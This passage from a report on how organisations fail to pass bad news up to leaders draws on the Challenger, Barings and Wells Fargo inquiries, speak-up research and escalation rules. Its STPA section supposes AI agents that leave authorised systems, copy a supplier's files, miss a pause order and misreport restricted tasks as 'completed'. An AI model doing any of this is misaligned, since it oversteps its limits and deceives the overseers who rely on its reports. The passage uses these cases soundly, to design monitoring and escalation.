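Much of the Commission's evidence fits her account. When Aldrich reread the flight readiness reviews, he found that from early 1985 they mentioned O-ring erosion only to note another instance that was of no concern. The Commission wrote that NASA and Thiokol ended up treating the faulty joint as "an acceptable flight risk". Reinartz's decision is harder to explain this way. His deputy told him to alert Aldrich, and he spoke to Aldrich by telephone that night. The organisation's structure may explain why Aldrich knew nothing about the waivers, but it did not prevent Reinartz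 from mentioning Thiokol's objection.

The remedy depends on which explanation is right. The Commission criticised NASA for having no system that required all levels of management to consider waivers. Such a system would have helped if managers were withholding problems they knew were serious. But if they no longer saw the damage as serious, headquarters would have received six waivers describing a familiar condition with an ample margin, and might well have accepted them too.

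### Barings

Barings, Britain's oldest merchant bank, collapsed on 26 February 1995 after Nick Leeson, who ran its futures subsidiary in Singapore, lost more money than the bank had. The Bank of England's inquiry published its findings that July in the Board of Banking Supervision's *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* (1995).

Leeson had authority to trade on price differences between the Singapore and Osaka exchanges, which carried very little risk if done properly. He also bet, without authority, on where Japanese share and bond prices would go. He hid the losses in account 88888, which he opened on 3 July 1992, according to Outlook India's *Lessons From Leeson*.

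Kenneth Clarke, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, told Parliament that the hidden losses exceeded £20 million by the end of 1993 (Hansard, 1995). In August 1994, Barings' internal auditors reviewed the Singapore office and recommended that Leeson give up control of the back office, which settled and recorded his trades. Barings did not act on this. The losses exceeded £200 million by the end of 1994 and had reached £827 million by the collapse, so about three quarters of them came in the last eight weeks.

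The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995) notes that Barings still had about £350 million of capital at the end of 1994 and might have survived if somebody had found the losses then. The group's draft accounts for 1994 showed a profit of £102 million. A quarter of the eventual losses came on a single day, so even an accurate monthly report to the board could have arrived too late.

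Leeson falsified records and reports, but he could not hide his need for cash. When a futures position loses value, the exchange makes a margin call, which is a demand for money to cover the loss. Most of the money came from London, where nobody independently checked his requests or compared them with known trades. Managers there generally believed the bank was lending it to clients. That would have meant Barings had lent clients more than £300 million against about £31 million of collateral, yet its credit committee never reviewed the loans.

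Some information about account 88888 also reached London, but Clarke told Parliament that nobody there analysed it. According to *Baring Securities had full details of Leeson trades, says Singapore report*, inspectors appointed in Singapore found that details of margin calls on all of Barings' trades there went to its securities arm every day. The Independent's *Bank's report on Barings to slate senior managers* describes how the Singapore exchange wrote to Simon Jones, a senior Barings manager in Asia, to demand an explanation of the account. The Independent reported that after Leeson disappeared, managers found the account within hours.

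Noticing was therefore the step that failed in London. Recording, the first step, had failed in Singapore, where Leeson both made the trades and controlled the books. He combined the roles of the worker and the production engineer in Tirole's example, so he did not need to offer anybody favours.

The reporting structure and Leeson's apparently excellent results made it easier to overlook the warning signs in London. Leeson nominally reported along more than one management line, so each manager could assume that another was watching him. Clarke told Parliament that no one at Barings accepted responsibility for Leeson's activities for the whole of 1994. A second reporting line helps only if someone on each line feels responsible for checking. Barings' management acknowledged at one point that Leeson's trading produced over 60% of the revenue of its worldwide derivatives business. The Independent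 reported that the chairman, Peter Baring, found these earnings "pleasantly surprising". Taylor wanted assistants to point out especially good results as well as bad ones, and the Board of Banking Supervision thought that such large profits from a supposedly riskless trade should have made managers suspicious.

### Wells Fargo

At Wells Fargo, an American bank, the danger came from thousands of small cases. Its Community Bank, the division that ran the branches, set sales targets that many employees could not meet honestly. Some sold customers unneeded products or opened accounts without the customers' permission. Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017) presents the findings of the bank's independent directors, whose law firm interviewed 100 people and searched 35 million documents.

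| Date | Who learned what |
|---|---|
| 2004 | An internal investigator writes that cases of staff cheating on sales targets have risen from 63 in 2000 to a projected 680 that year. |
| Late 2013 | After a newspaper exposes bad practices in Los Angeles, the chief executive, John Stumpf, asks how many employees have lost their jobs over such violations. The answer is about 1% of Community Bank staff, and he takes it as good news. |
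| February 2014 | Management first describes sales practices to the board as a "noteworthy risk". |
| Early 2015 | The board hears from management that the risk has decreased. |
| May 2015 | Los Angeles sues the bank. The board's Risk Committee has asked for the total number of dismissals across the Community Bank, but receives a presentation that mentions only 230. |
| October 2015 | Carrie Tolstedt, head of the Community Bank, reports to the full board. Many directors think that she is playing the problem down. |
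| May 2016 | The board's audit committee receives accurate figures: 1,327 dismissals in 2014 and 960 in 2015. |
| September 2016 | The bank settles with regulators, and the board learns that it has dismissed about 5,300 people since January 2011. |

The directors emphasise that they first learned the total from the settlements. But the audit committee already had a good idea of the scale four months earlier, in May 2016, when it received the two annual figures, which add up to 2,287, or 43% of that total.

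The bank recorded the dismissals, and its investigators looked into individual cases. But the bank first failed to recognise the wider problem, because each department dealt with its own part. Lawyers handled one lawsuit at a time, and auditors tested controls and mostly found them effective. The personnel department had a lot of information but no way to combine it into a report on sales practices. The forty contracts signed by the packaging company's AI agent posed the same difficulty, because each was within the limit and only the total was alarming.

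Wells Fargo's structure made it unlikely that anyone outside the Community Bank would work out the total number of dismissals. Each division had its own risk and personnel staff, under the motto "run it like you own it". The company's chief risk officer depended for information on the Community Bank's own risk officer, who answered mainly to Tolstedt, whose business she was supposed to check. The directors found that Tolstedt and this officer kept the number of dismissals from the board. They thought the two probably wanted to deal with the problem on their own terms, not to encourage misconduct.

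Stumpf failed at the fifth step, understanding, when he took the 1% figure to mean that 99% of employees behaved properly. The figure included only employees the bank had caught, and a new 1% lost their jobs every year. The total of 5,300 averages about 1,000 people a year over five years.

The Community Bank also had a figure for the share of new accounts into which customers put more than a trivial sum. It fell from about 90% in 2005 to below 80% in 2012, which suggested that many customers did not want their accounts. But an indicator becomes less useful to leaders once the people it measures have a reason to manipulate it. Managers' bonuses came to depend partly on this figure, and some employees moved customers' money between accounts to make new ones look used. A consultant later identified about 1.5 million accounts that staff might have funded in this way.

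### Information that stayed below and information that looked harmless

Some crucial information never left the lower levels. Thiokol's objection did not reach Aldrich or Moore, and Leeson kept the true size of his losses to himself. Leaders cannot ask about something they do not suspect, so information must have a route to them that does not depend on the person holding it. Barings could have had someone other than Leeson record his trades, and the Thiokol engineers might have used a direct line to Aldrich if NASA had offered one.

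More often, leaders or their immediate staff received information that lacked the detail that made it important. Lucas heard that a concern had been resolved, Barings' London office received requests for cash that looked like client loans, and Wells Fargo's directors read that a noteworthy risk was declining. A question might have recovered the missing detail. Lucas could have asked whether the engineers who had objected now agreed, and a Barings director could have asked why a trade with almost no risk needed so much cash.

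The Risk Committee at Wells Fargo asked for the total number of dismissals and was still given an incomplete figure of 230. Leaders who ask for a total also need to check which period and places it covers and which kinds of case it leaves out. A second source also helps. If someone had combined the personnel records, the committee could have got the number of dismissals without going through Tolstedt.

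These cases do not fit the prediction of Crawford and Sobel's model that delegates report disasters accurately and blur only better news. The manager in that model does not want a large budget for a hopeless project, whereas Leeson wanted more money the worse things became. His interests were so far from the bank's that, in the model, his reports could carry no information. Tirole's model fits both banks better, because at each the person who should have checked a delegate either depended on that delegate or was that delegate. NASA had a related weakness, because Thiokol had to warn its own customer. The Commission concluded that Thiokol's management reversed its position to accommodate Marshall.

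### What inquiries cannot show

Investigators know the outcome, so they can pick out the documents that matter more easily than the people involved could at the time. On the evening before the Challenger launch, the evidence on temperature was mixed, because soot had also blown past an O-ring on a flight at 75°F (24°C). Roger Boisjoly, one of the two engineers who opposed the launch longest, admitted that he could not quantify his concern. The shuttle had flown 24 times without such an accident. When the opposition criticised Barings' regulators in Parliament, Clarke replied, "I have hindsight. The board has hindsight." He was defending his government's record, but the point applies to any inquiry.

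Governments and companies set up inquiries mainly after disasters. Mulloy testified that managers at his level at NASA routinely settled problems without telling Aldrich or Moore, and presumably they did so before many of the flights that returned safely. Wells Fargo's decentralised structure had been part of the bank's success for decades. To learn whether such practices make disasters more likely, a researcher would have to compare organisations that had disasters with similar ones that did not, and inquiries rarely examine the second group.

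Witnesses often have good reason to say they did not know. Ignorance was the best defence for Moore, Aldrich and the Wells Fargo directors. Mulloy testified that he had told everyone about the O-ring problem, but the Commission found that the readiness documents for the flight did not mention it. The South China Morning Post reported that Ron Baker, Leeson's superior in London, alleged that senior managers had known of a fraud since early January 1995, but Baker had his own reputation to protect. Leeson and Tolstedt, who probably knew most, declined to take part in the inquiries. Documents written at the time, such as waivers and committee papers, are therefore better evidence than recollections, although they can also omit what their writers preferred not to record.

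Investigators may have a stake in what they find. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *One Take on the Report of the Independent Directors of Wells Fargo* (2017) calls the bank's report an "in-house" analysis. It notes that the directors released the report two weeks before the shareholders' meeting, and that a firm advising shareholders had recommended voting against all four directors who oversaw it. One of the four, Enrique Hernandez, chaired the Risk Committee, according to a briefing by the California State Assembly. He therefore helped lead the investigation which reported that his own committee had been misinformed. The directors did criticise the board, for example for not insisting on more detailed plans, but placed most of the blame on management.

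The Barings inquiry had a similar difficulty. *‘The Old Lady and the Alchemist’ or ‘The Collapse of Barings’* objects that the Governor of the Bank of England chaired it, although the Bank was the lead regulator. As a partial safeguard, the board's independent members reviewed the regulators' role separately, with help from outside experts. The later Singapore report's findings "contrast heavily" with those of earlier inquiries, according to *Barings Report Attacks 'Institutional Incompetence'*, which is a reason for caution about relying on a single official account of such an event.

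Above all, inquiries do not count the warnings that proved groundless. George Hardy, the Marshall manager who had been appalled by Thiokol's recommendation, testified that the argument that night was much like those before many earlier flights. If he was right, a rule that sent every such argument to Aldrich would have sent him many that came to nothing. Suppose, too, that Barings' auditors made 300 recommendations in 1994 and only the one about Leeson concerned a fatal weakness. The inquiry would quote that one, and readers would find it hard to see how anyone could have missed it. A rule that sent all 300 to the chief executive would have had a precision of one in 300, and he would have found the important one much harder to spot. Without the number of false alarms, an inquiry cannot show how low an organisation should set its escalation thresholds.

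## Experiments and surveys on staff who withhold or soften bad news

Researchers have studied how often, and why, staff withhold bad news in cases that don't end in disaster. They have staged small pieces of bad news in laboratories, asked employees what they never told their bosses, and counted the errors that hospital staff report.

### Reluctance to pass on bad news

The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect* describes a 1970 experiment in which the psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser recruited people to compare deodorants. During the task, participants overheard that a man called Glenn Lester should phone home immediately. Some heard that there was very good news for him, and others that there was very bad news. Lester then walked in. Nine participants with good news gave him the whole message at once, but only two with bad news did. Those with bad news took longer, and more often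 told him to call home without mentioning what kind of news it was. The two groups reported feeling equally responsible for telling him.

Nine against two is a large difference, but it is uncertain because the numbers are so small. Part of it may come from eagerness to share good news. A 2010 study by Jayson Dibble and Timothy Levine found that both this eagerness and a dislike of giving bad news affect how fast people speak. On the other hand, Rosen and Tesser's participants had not caused the news and Lester had no power over them, whereas an employee who reports her own mistake to her boss has far more to lose.

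Leaving out the word "bad" did Lester little harm, because he would learn the rest when he called. But a finance director who hears only that she might look at the packaging contract some time may not look at it until the 14 days have passed. The psychologist Fiona Lee found that people in organisations tend to soften bad news with polite and friendly wording more than they suppress it.

In an experiment by Charles Bond and Evan Anderson, participants gave people their test results. They took much longer to deliver bad results than good ones if they believed the test-taker could see them, but delivered both equally fast if they believed they were out of sight. Bond and Anderson concluded that people hesitate over bad news in order to look suitably sorry, and feel little private discomfort about delivering it.

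Later experiments disagree about why people are reluctant to give bad news. *Sharing Good and Bad News with Friends and Strangers* (2013), which studied 165 pairs of women, found the same reluctance between friends as between strangers, and its results mostly supported Bond and Anderson's explanation. *It's More Than Self-Presentation*, an experiment with 309 people, found equal reluctance face to face, by text message and by email, which fitted better with a real fear of upsetting the recipient. An anonymous channel should free messengers to speak if they are mainly protecting their image, but it will help less if they are afraid of hurting somebody.

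Reluctance also depends on how much the news matters. *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown* describes an experiment in which researchers "lost" postcards on public transport in Paris, Madrid, London, Geneva and Frankfurt. Finders returned more cards with good news than with bad, but only if the message was important, and not in Madrid. Finders never meet the recipient, so fear of looking callous can hardly explain this result. The pattern is unfortunate for leaders, who most need to hear bad news when it is important.

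People who deliver bad news have some reason to worry that they will be liked less for it, even if they did not cause it. In an experiment reported by the British Psychological Society, a research assistant drew a number from a hat to decide whether a participant won an extra $2, then handed it to a colleague to read out. Participants who lost rated the colleague as less likeable than winners did.

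### What employees do not tell their bosses

For *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin interviewed 40 full-time employees who were studying part-time for a business degree. Of these, 34 (85%) had at least once felt unable to tell their bosses about an issue they thought important. About half felt comfortable speaking up in general. Others could speak up only to certain people or about certain matters, usually a specific task or project rather than a wider problem in the organisation.

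Respondents most often kept quiet about the poor performance of a colleague or boss, which 37.5% mentioned, followed by problems with how the organisation worked (35%). One in five had kept quiet about an ethical question or unfair treatment.

The 85% figure is compatible with staff who report nearly everything, as well as with staff who report very little. Suppose an employee has ten important concerns a year and a 95% chance of raising each one. Over four years, the average time these interviewees had spent in their jobs, the chance that she keeps quiet at least once is 87% (1 − 0.95^40). The interviewees had also volunteered for a study about speaking to superiors, which may have attracted people with notable experiences to describe.

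Their reasons are more informative than the total. Most gave several:

| Feared result of speaking up | Share of interviewees |
|---|---|
| A label such as "troublemaker" or "complainer" | 30% |
| Damage to a working relationship | 27.5% |
| No change, so the effort would be wasted | 25% |
| Punishment, such as losing a job or promotion | 22.5% |
| Harm or embarrassment to someone else | 20% |

A rule against retaliation mainly addresses the fourth of these fears. It cannot stop colleagues from avoiding someone they see as a complainer, and it gives staff no reason to think management will act. Few of these fears could silence an AI agent, although agents may hide failures for other reasons.

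Of the 34 people who had kept quiet, 26 said that colleagues also knew about the issue and were uncomfortable raising it. Some had learned from a colleague's experience. One woman decided not to raise a complaint after hearing what the boss had told someone with the same complaint. Such shared silence weakens the theoretical argument for asking a second person who was there, because both people may have the same reason to say nothing.

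Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, looked for the unspoken rules behind such decisions. In four studies, beginning with interviews at a large corporation, they examined beliefs about when speaking up is risky or inappropriate that people hold without questioning them. These beliefs made employees reluctant to offer even suggestions meant to help the company. A reader's note on the paper, *Implicit voice theories* (2012), lists five:

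- The boss identifies with the present way of doing things and will take criticism of it personally.
- You need solid data or a solution before you speak.
- You should not go over your boss's head.
- You should not embarrass your boss.
- Speaking up will hurt your career.

According to the same note, these beliefs help explain silence that other known causes don't fully account for. Employees who follow them may not feel afraid. Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut* quotes the paper as saying that they can experience their reluctance "as a sense of inappropriateness". Telling such employees that they have nothing to fear doesn't address their reason for staying silent.

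The belief that staff need solid data before speaking up probably does the most to prevent early warnings. Roger Boisjoly could not quantify his concern about Challenger's O-rings, and an engineer who held this belief would not have raised it.

Managers have some influence over how much subordinates distort what they report. Janet Fulk and Sirish Mani surveyed more than 300 employees of a public utility, from clerks to managers, and found less distortion where subordinates trusted their supervisor and felt supported. They found more distortion among subordinates who were unsure what their role required. NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up* describes an experiment and two surveys by Elizabeth Morrison, Kelly See and Caitlin Pan, who found that feeling powerless plays a key part in employees' silence.

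### Optimistic status reports

A project manager who has to report regularly cannot stay silent, but he can make the project look healthier than it is. *Positive Psychology in Information Technology Project Management* cites a 2007 study by Snow, Keil and Wallace, who found bias, generally optimistic, in more than 60% of the status reports they examined. It also mentions the "ninety percent" syndrome, in which managers exaggerate how much of a project they have finished. The Project Management Institute's code of ethics already forbids misleading or partial reports.

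The 60% figure does not distinguish slight exaggeration from serious deception. But even mild bias is hard for a leader to correct if only some managers are biased. Suppose that 60% of managers overstate progress by ten percentage points and the rest report accurately. A director who subtracts the average overstatement, six points, from every report will still overestimate the first group's progress by four points, and will penalise the accurate managers by underestimating theirs by six.

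Staff seem to bias their reports most on the projects where bias does the most harm. *Biased project status reports*, a survey of 91 professionals who had worked on computer systems for government agencies, found that they were more likely to bias their reports on projects that were large, important and weakly controlled. The survey relies on people admitting to bias, and it cannot detect a manager who sincerely believes an impossible schedule, even though that manager's report misleads leadership just as badly.

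### Executives who hear a warning and do not act

HealthCare.gov, the American government's website for buying health insurance, opened on 1 October 2013 and barely worked for its first weeks. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Pitfalls of Project Status Reporting*, outside consultants had clearly warned of many of its problems in late March, and some high-ranking White House officials were briefed on their report in April. Some lawmakers said that Congress had heard as late as September that the $630 million project was on track, so the bad news had apparently not reached Congress.

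The information-systems researcher Mark Keil and two colleagues call the second problem the "deaf effect". It is a failure at the last of the five steps, understanding in time, and better reporting from lower levels does little to fix it.

However, outsiders can't easily tell whether a leader ignored a warning or weighed it and decided to go ahead. The officials briefed in April may have thought that the contractors could fix the problems by October, or that a delay would do more harm than a bad launch. If leaders had to answer each serious warning in writing, there would at least be evidence of whether they had weighed it.

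Failing to act on a warning can also discourage later ones. A quarter of Milliken's interviewees kept quiet because they expected nothing to change, and an executive's inaction gives staff reason to expect the same. If the executive then hears fewer warnings, he may conclude that the organisation has fewer problems.

### Why better-led hospital units reported more errors

Amy Edmondson, who co-authored the study of unspoken beliefs, came across a similar trap in hospitals. Her 1996 study, summarised in Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, compared eight units in two teaching hospitals. She expected well-led units to make fewer drug errors. Over six months, trained investigators looked for errors by reading patients' charts, visiting the units and collecting confidential reports. Separately, 159 nurses, doctors and pharmacists answered a survey about their unit.

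Error rates ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per thousand patient days, and were higher in units whose staff had a higher opinion of their nurse manager. The correlation between a unit's error rate and how well its manager coached staff was 0.74, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation.

Edmondson's explanation was that staff in these units were more willing to report errors. When she separated the errors by how investigators had found them, those known only from voluntary reports correlated at 0.79 with the manager's coaching. Those that investigators also found in the charts correlated at 0.31, which was not statistically significant. A second researcher, who had seen neither the error rates nor the survey, ranked the units by how openly staff discussed mistakes. His ranking closely matched the error rates, except for one unit. In the most authoritarian unit, a nurse who had hurt a patient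 said the manager made her feel "on trial".

The number of reported errors can mislead leadership. Suppose Ward A makes 40 errors in six months and its staff report 60% of them, so it files 24 reports. Ward B makes 60 errors and its staff report 10%, so it files 6. A hospital director who sees only the reports will praise Ward B. If Ward A then cuts its errors to 35 and its staff report 80% of them, its count rises to 28, even though its patients are safer and the director knows more about the errors.

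With only eight units, the difference between 0.79 and 0.31 could easily be chance, and Edmondson acknowledged that she could not separate actual errors from detected ones. Larger studies have often found the reverse. In *The Impact of Safety Organizing, Trusted Leadership, and Care Pathways*, Vogus and Sutcliffe (2007) surveyed 1,033 nurses in 78 units and counted the errors that staff reported over the next six months. Units whose nurses habitually discussed errors and questioned their own routines had fewer reports. Vogus and Sutcliffe add that most earlier studies found the same. In the review *Nurses' safety attitudes and their impact on patient outcomes in acute‐care hospitals*, four of six studies linked positive attitudes to safety with fewer medication errors.

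But Vogus and Sutcliffe's data also contain something like Edmondson's result. In a unit with average safety habits, each extra point of trust in the manager on a seven-point scale went with about 22% more reported errors. They argue that fewer reports indicate safer care, because managers with fewer reports rated their units as safer. This evidence is weak, since a manager who receives few reports would naturally think her unit safe. They also cite earlier research in which reporting systems captured only 5–15% of medication errors. If that is typical, a unit could double its count by reporting 10% of its errors instead of 5%.

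Good habits probably prevent errors, and trust probably leads staff to report more of those that remain, so a count of recorded errors cannot by itself show whether errors or reporting changed. In *Relationships between nurse managers' work activities, nurses' job satisfaction, patient satisfaction*, two hospitals had nearly 10 and 15 times as many recorded medication errors as a third. Differences in care seem unlikely to explain the whole gap.

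National figures from England support this caution. Howell, Burns and colleagues (2015), in *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?*, analysed almost 5.9 million reports that staff at 148 hospital trusts, the bodies that run English hospitals, had sent to a national database. Trusts sent 66,931 reports between 2003 and 2005, when the system was new, and over a million in a single year by 2013, an increase too large to be explained by hospitals becoming more dangerous. After adjusting for how ill patients were, they found practically no relation between a trust's reporting rate and its death rate, and they advise against using reporting rates to judge safety.

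A count of reported errors becomes useful once leadership has an independent estimate of how many errors staff leave out. If an auditor reads a random sample of patients' charts and finds 40 errors, of which staff had reported 10, the unit reports about a quarter of its errors. The director can repeat the check a year later to see whether reports rose because staff made more errors or because they reported a larger share of them.

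### Attempts to make people report

Training in how to speak up has the best evidence behind it, and the results are mixed. O'Donovan and McAuliffe (2020), in *A systematic review exploring the content and outcomes of interventions*, found 14 attempts in health care to make staff more willing to speak. These are some of the more informative ones:

| Training | What the researchers measured | Result |
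|---|---|---|
| Workshop for anaesthetists on ways to speak up | Conduct in simulations | Improvement |
| Another such workshop | Conduct in simulations | No significant change; only 25% spoke up to a fellow anaesthetist |
| Teamwork training | Conduct in a simulated resuscitation, against a control group | More questions, sharing of information and assertiveness |
| Videos of senior staff asking nurses to speak up | Survey scores and lists of nurses' behaviour, against a control group | Improvement; none in the control group |
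| Videos of doctors describing hard conversations from their time as interns | Interns' attitudes, and their conduct in practice exercises | Better attitudes to speaking up to seniors; no significant change in conduct |

The interns in the last row came to think better of speaking up to senior colleagues but did not measurably do it more. That is a reason for caution about the whole field, because many studies do not measure conduct. *An integrative systematic review of employee silence and voice in healthcare* collects the questions that researchers use. In one of them, a nurse imagines that a senior colleague and good friend has given a drug to the wrong patient, then rates how likely she would be to ask her friend to report it. She can tick "very likely" without facing the consequences of actually asking.

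Even behaviour in a simulation may make the training look more effective than it is. In the first workshop in the table, the researchers told the anaesthetists that they would have chances to practise speaking up, and the scores were still lower than the researchers had expected.

Researchers also do not agree on what success looks like. O'Donovan and McAuliffe describe one programme after which staff reported more concerns about colleagues' behaviour, and another after which the hospital recorded fewer near misses and serious events. They present both results as improvements, but given Edmondson's study, the second could also mean that staff had stopped reporting.

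The evidence for protecting staff from punishment is weaker than the wide support for it suggests. *To Err Is Human* (2000), an influential report on medical error from the American National Academies, recommended that hospitals adopt non-punitive reporting systems. In England, Howell and colleagues found that staff reported slightly less at trusts they thought punished people involved in incidents (a correlation of −0.18). Staff reported slightly more at trusts they thought encouraged reporting (0.26), gave feedback on changes (0.20) or kept reports confidential (0.17). These correlations are weak, and they don't establish cause because trusts were not randomly assigned to different practices. Still, encouragement and feedback were at least as closely related to reporting as the absence of punishment was, which fits what Milliken's interviewees said about the futility of speaking up.

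American aviation combines several of these measures. Since 1976, NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System for the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates flying and can suspend pilots' licences. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others report to NASA instead of the regulator, and NASA removes their names before sharing the reports. The regulator generally imposes no penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days, though this does not cover crimes or accidents.

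The scheme is confidential, not anonymous, so NASA's analysts can call the person who filed a report with questions before they remove the name. A company that accepts only anonymous notes cannot do this. Because the scheme covers the whole country, there is no similar group of pilots without it to compare. Flying has become much safer since 1976 for many other reasons, such as better aircraft and training, so nobody can say how much of the improvement is due to the reports.

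The evidence on anonymous channels is mostly indirect. Bond and Anderson's results for unseen messengers suggest that such channels should help, but the experiment with texts and emails suggests that distance alone may not be enough. Neither anonymity nor whistleblower protection laws help employees who expect management to ignore them.

Independent auditors avoid most of the fears described in Milliken's interviews because they do not need the goodwill of the people they report on. The evidence on auditors and other outside reviewers comes from individual cases. Barings' internal auditors told the bank to take the back office away from Leeson, and HealthCare.gov's consultants warned of problems six months before the site launched. Both warnings reached managers but did not prevent the failures. These cases probably understate how useful auditors are, because an audit that prevents a disaster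 seldom becomes widely known.

When staff report many incidents, the important ones can be harder to find. In the English database, 70.3% of incidents had caused no harm, and reporters judged that 0.9% had caused severe harm or death. At a million reports a year, that would be about 9,000 grave cases. The severity label makes these easy to pick out, but it records only the harm that occurred. A potentially fatal dose that a nurse stopped at the bedside is therefore labelled "no harm", the same as a paperwork error.

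## Escalation thresholds in safety engineering and the trials of them

A hospital director who wants to hear about nearly fatal doses, but not about paperwork errors, can leave staff to judge each case or can write a rule beforehand. Safety engineers prefer the rule. They work out what the person in charge must know to keep a system out of danger, then design reports that supply it. Nuclear regulators, ships' masters, army officers and doctors have written such rules, and doctors in Australia have tested one in a randomised trial.

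### How a controller comes to hold a false picture

*A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, by the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson, introduced the theory STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). STAMP treats an accident as a loss of control, which can happen even when every part works as its designers specified. Older methods treat an accident as a chain of failures, such as moisture corroding a tank until the metal weakens and the tank bursts.

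The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander. Its software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as sensors on the legs detected the ground. The same sensors gave a false signal when the legs unfolded. Engineers expected this, but nobody had put it in the software's requirements, so the software shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

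In STAMP, a controller is a person or device that gives orders to a process. It chooses its orders using a process model, which is its picture of the process's state, and feedback keeps that picture current. The lander's software had a false process model because it treated noise from the legs as a landing. A chief executive is also a controller, and her process model is what she believes her staff and AI agents are doing.

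STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is the hazard analysis based on STAMP. *STPA Handbook* applies it to organisations as well as machines, and *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) counts people, teams, computer programs and AI agents among the possible controllers. A hypothetical company can illustrate STPA's four steps. Its research team runs 500 AI agents that write and test software. The chief executive sets the budget, decides which outside systems the agents may use, and can order the team to pause all the agents.

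The analyst begins with the losses the company wants to avoid, such as harm to outsiders, and the hazards that could lead to them. One hazard is that agents work in another company's systems without permission. The corresponding constraint is that agents must stay within authorised systems, and if they leave, someone who can stop them must find out in time.

Next, the analyst draws the control structure. Orders go down from the chief executive to the team and from the team to the agents. Feedback goes up from the agents to the team in logs and reports, and from the team to the chief executive in a report every Thursday. Leveson and Thomas note that such a drawing sometimes reveals a serious flaw at once, for example a manager who gives orders without the feedback needed to choose them.

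The third step is to ask how each order could be unsafe. According to Leveson and Thomas, there are only four ways, and the order to pause the agents illustrates all of them:

- The chief executive doesn't give the order while agents are inside a supplier's server.
- She gives it when it does harm, for example while agents are halfway through moving a customer database.
- She gives it too late, after the agents have copied the supplier's files.
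- She lifts the pause too soon, before the team has closed the route the agents used.

Finally, the analyst works backwards from each unsafe order to its possible causes. If the chief executive did not order a pause, she may have believed that nothing was wrong. Leveson and Thomas give four reasons for such a false belief: the feedback doesn't exist, arrives late or never, is wrong, or is right but the controller misreads or ignores it. In this company, the list might look like this:

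| Feedback | What happens | What the chief executive wrongly believes |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | The company keeps no record of connections to outside computers, because it thinks the agents cannot make any | The agents work only on company machines |
| Missing | The team gives the agents a more capable model, and nobody has to report the change | The safeguards she approved last year are still adequate |
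| Missing | Her order to pause never reaches 40 agents on rented computers, and nobody checks | All 500 agents have stopped |
| Late | An agent enters a supplier's server on Friday night, and the next report is due on Thursday | Nothing unusual happened at the weekend |
| Wrong | Agents mark a task "completed" without saying that they got around a restriction | The agents can do the work within their limits |
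| Wrong | The program that counts incidents crashes, and the dashboard goes on showing zero | The agents have had a quiet month |
| Right but misread | The team reports "unexpected network traffic, resolved" | Someone has repaired a technical fault |

The case of the outdated safeguards is adapted from *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), which lists as a hazard a mismatch between safeguards and the deployed model's abilities. Its remedy is to detect the mismatch and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model to what they can cover. In this company, any change of model would therefore have to trigger a report, even if the new model had done nothing wrong.

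A change of model matters because the chief executive's earlier approval rested on an assumption about what the agents could do. Leveson and Thomas recommend recording such assumptions during design and watching for signs that one no longer holds. "The agents cannot reach the internet" would be a good one to record. If it turns out to be false, the chief executive should hear about it before anyone has worked out whether an agent did harm.

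Leveson and Thomas also want decision makers to have direct links to the people who hold safety information, because a chain of command may lose or alter it. They argue that staff need to be told what to look for, and they criticise the common advice to be "mindful of weak signals". In their view, that advice mainly serves as a pretext for blaming people after an accident, when hindsight has made the signal look strong.

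The evidence that STPA works comes largely from people who developed it. Leveson and Thomas report that, in every comparison they know of, STPA found all the accident scenarios that older methods found and many more. In some comparisons, only STPA found the cause of a real accident that the analysts had not been told about. These results are encouraging, but finding more scenarios does not necessarily mean fewer accidents. STPA also gives a company little help in deciding which scenarios deserve its leaders' attention, because it deliberately considers the worst case and leaves out how likely each scenario is.

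### Rules that fix what to report

Besides an event, a recipient and a deadline, an escalation threshold needs a default action for when people are unsure or the superior doesn't answer.

American nuclear power plants have one of the most detailed sets of thresholds. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors* sets out when an operator must notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The main events are:

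- Within one hour: the operator declares an emergency, or departs from the plant's technical specifications (its operating limits) under a provision that permits this.
- Within four hours: the technical specifications force a shutdown, the reactor protection system acts while the reactor is running, or the operator plans a news release about a matter of health, safety or the environment.
- Within eight hours: someone finds a safety barrier seriously degraded, an ambulance takes a radioactively contaminated person to hospital, or the plant loses a major part of its ability to assess or communicate about an emergency.

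Staff can recognise most of these events without guessing whether the NRC would be interested. Including news releases is a clever choice, because the regulator should not have to learn from the press about an event important enough to announce. Some entries still call for judgement, such as whether a barrier is "seriously" degraded.

The rule also limits unnecessary reports. Operators need not report when a protection system activates as part of a planned test, or when a single component fails but its backup was working. The NRC says it needs immediate reports because it may have to act to protect the public or may need accurate information to respond to public concern. It also aims to spare operators from reporting events of little or no safety significance.

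If the dedicated telephone system fails, operators must use any other method that gets the report through. They must also call again if conditions get worse, and report any plant behaviour they do not understand. This last duty would have been useful at NASA, where a list of launch criteria omitted the temperature of the booster joints, but it applies only during an event the operator has already reported. The NRC's newer rules in Part 53 of the Code of Federal Regulations keep the same three deadlines.

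A ship's master also has this problem, because he has to sleep while another officer is in charge of the bridge. International standards for seafarers list when the officer of the watch must call the master, and masters add their own standing orders, often with figures. A master might write, "Call me if visibility falls below three miles or if another ship will pass within one mile." The officer must also call if he fails to sight land or a navigation mark by the expected time, so the master can infer more from not being called than Taylor's manager could from an empty list of exceptions. The officer must call if he has any doubt, but he must not wait for the master before acting to keep the ship safe.

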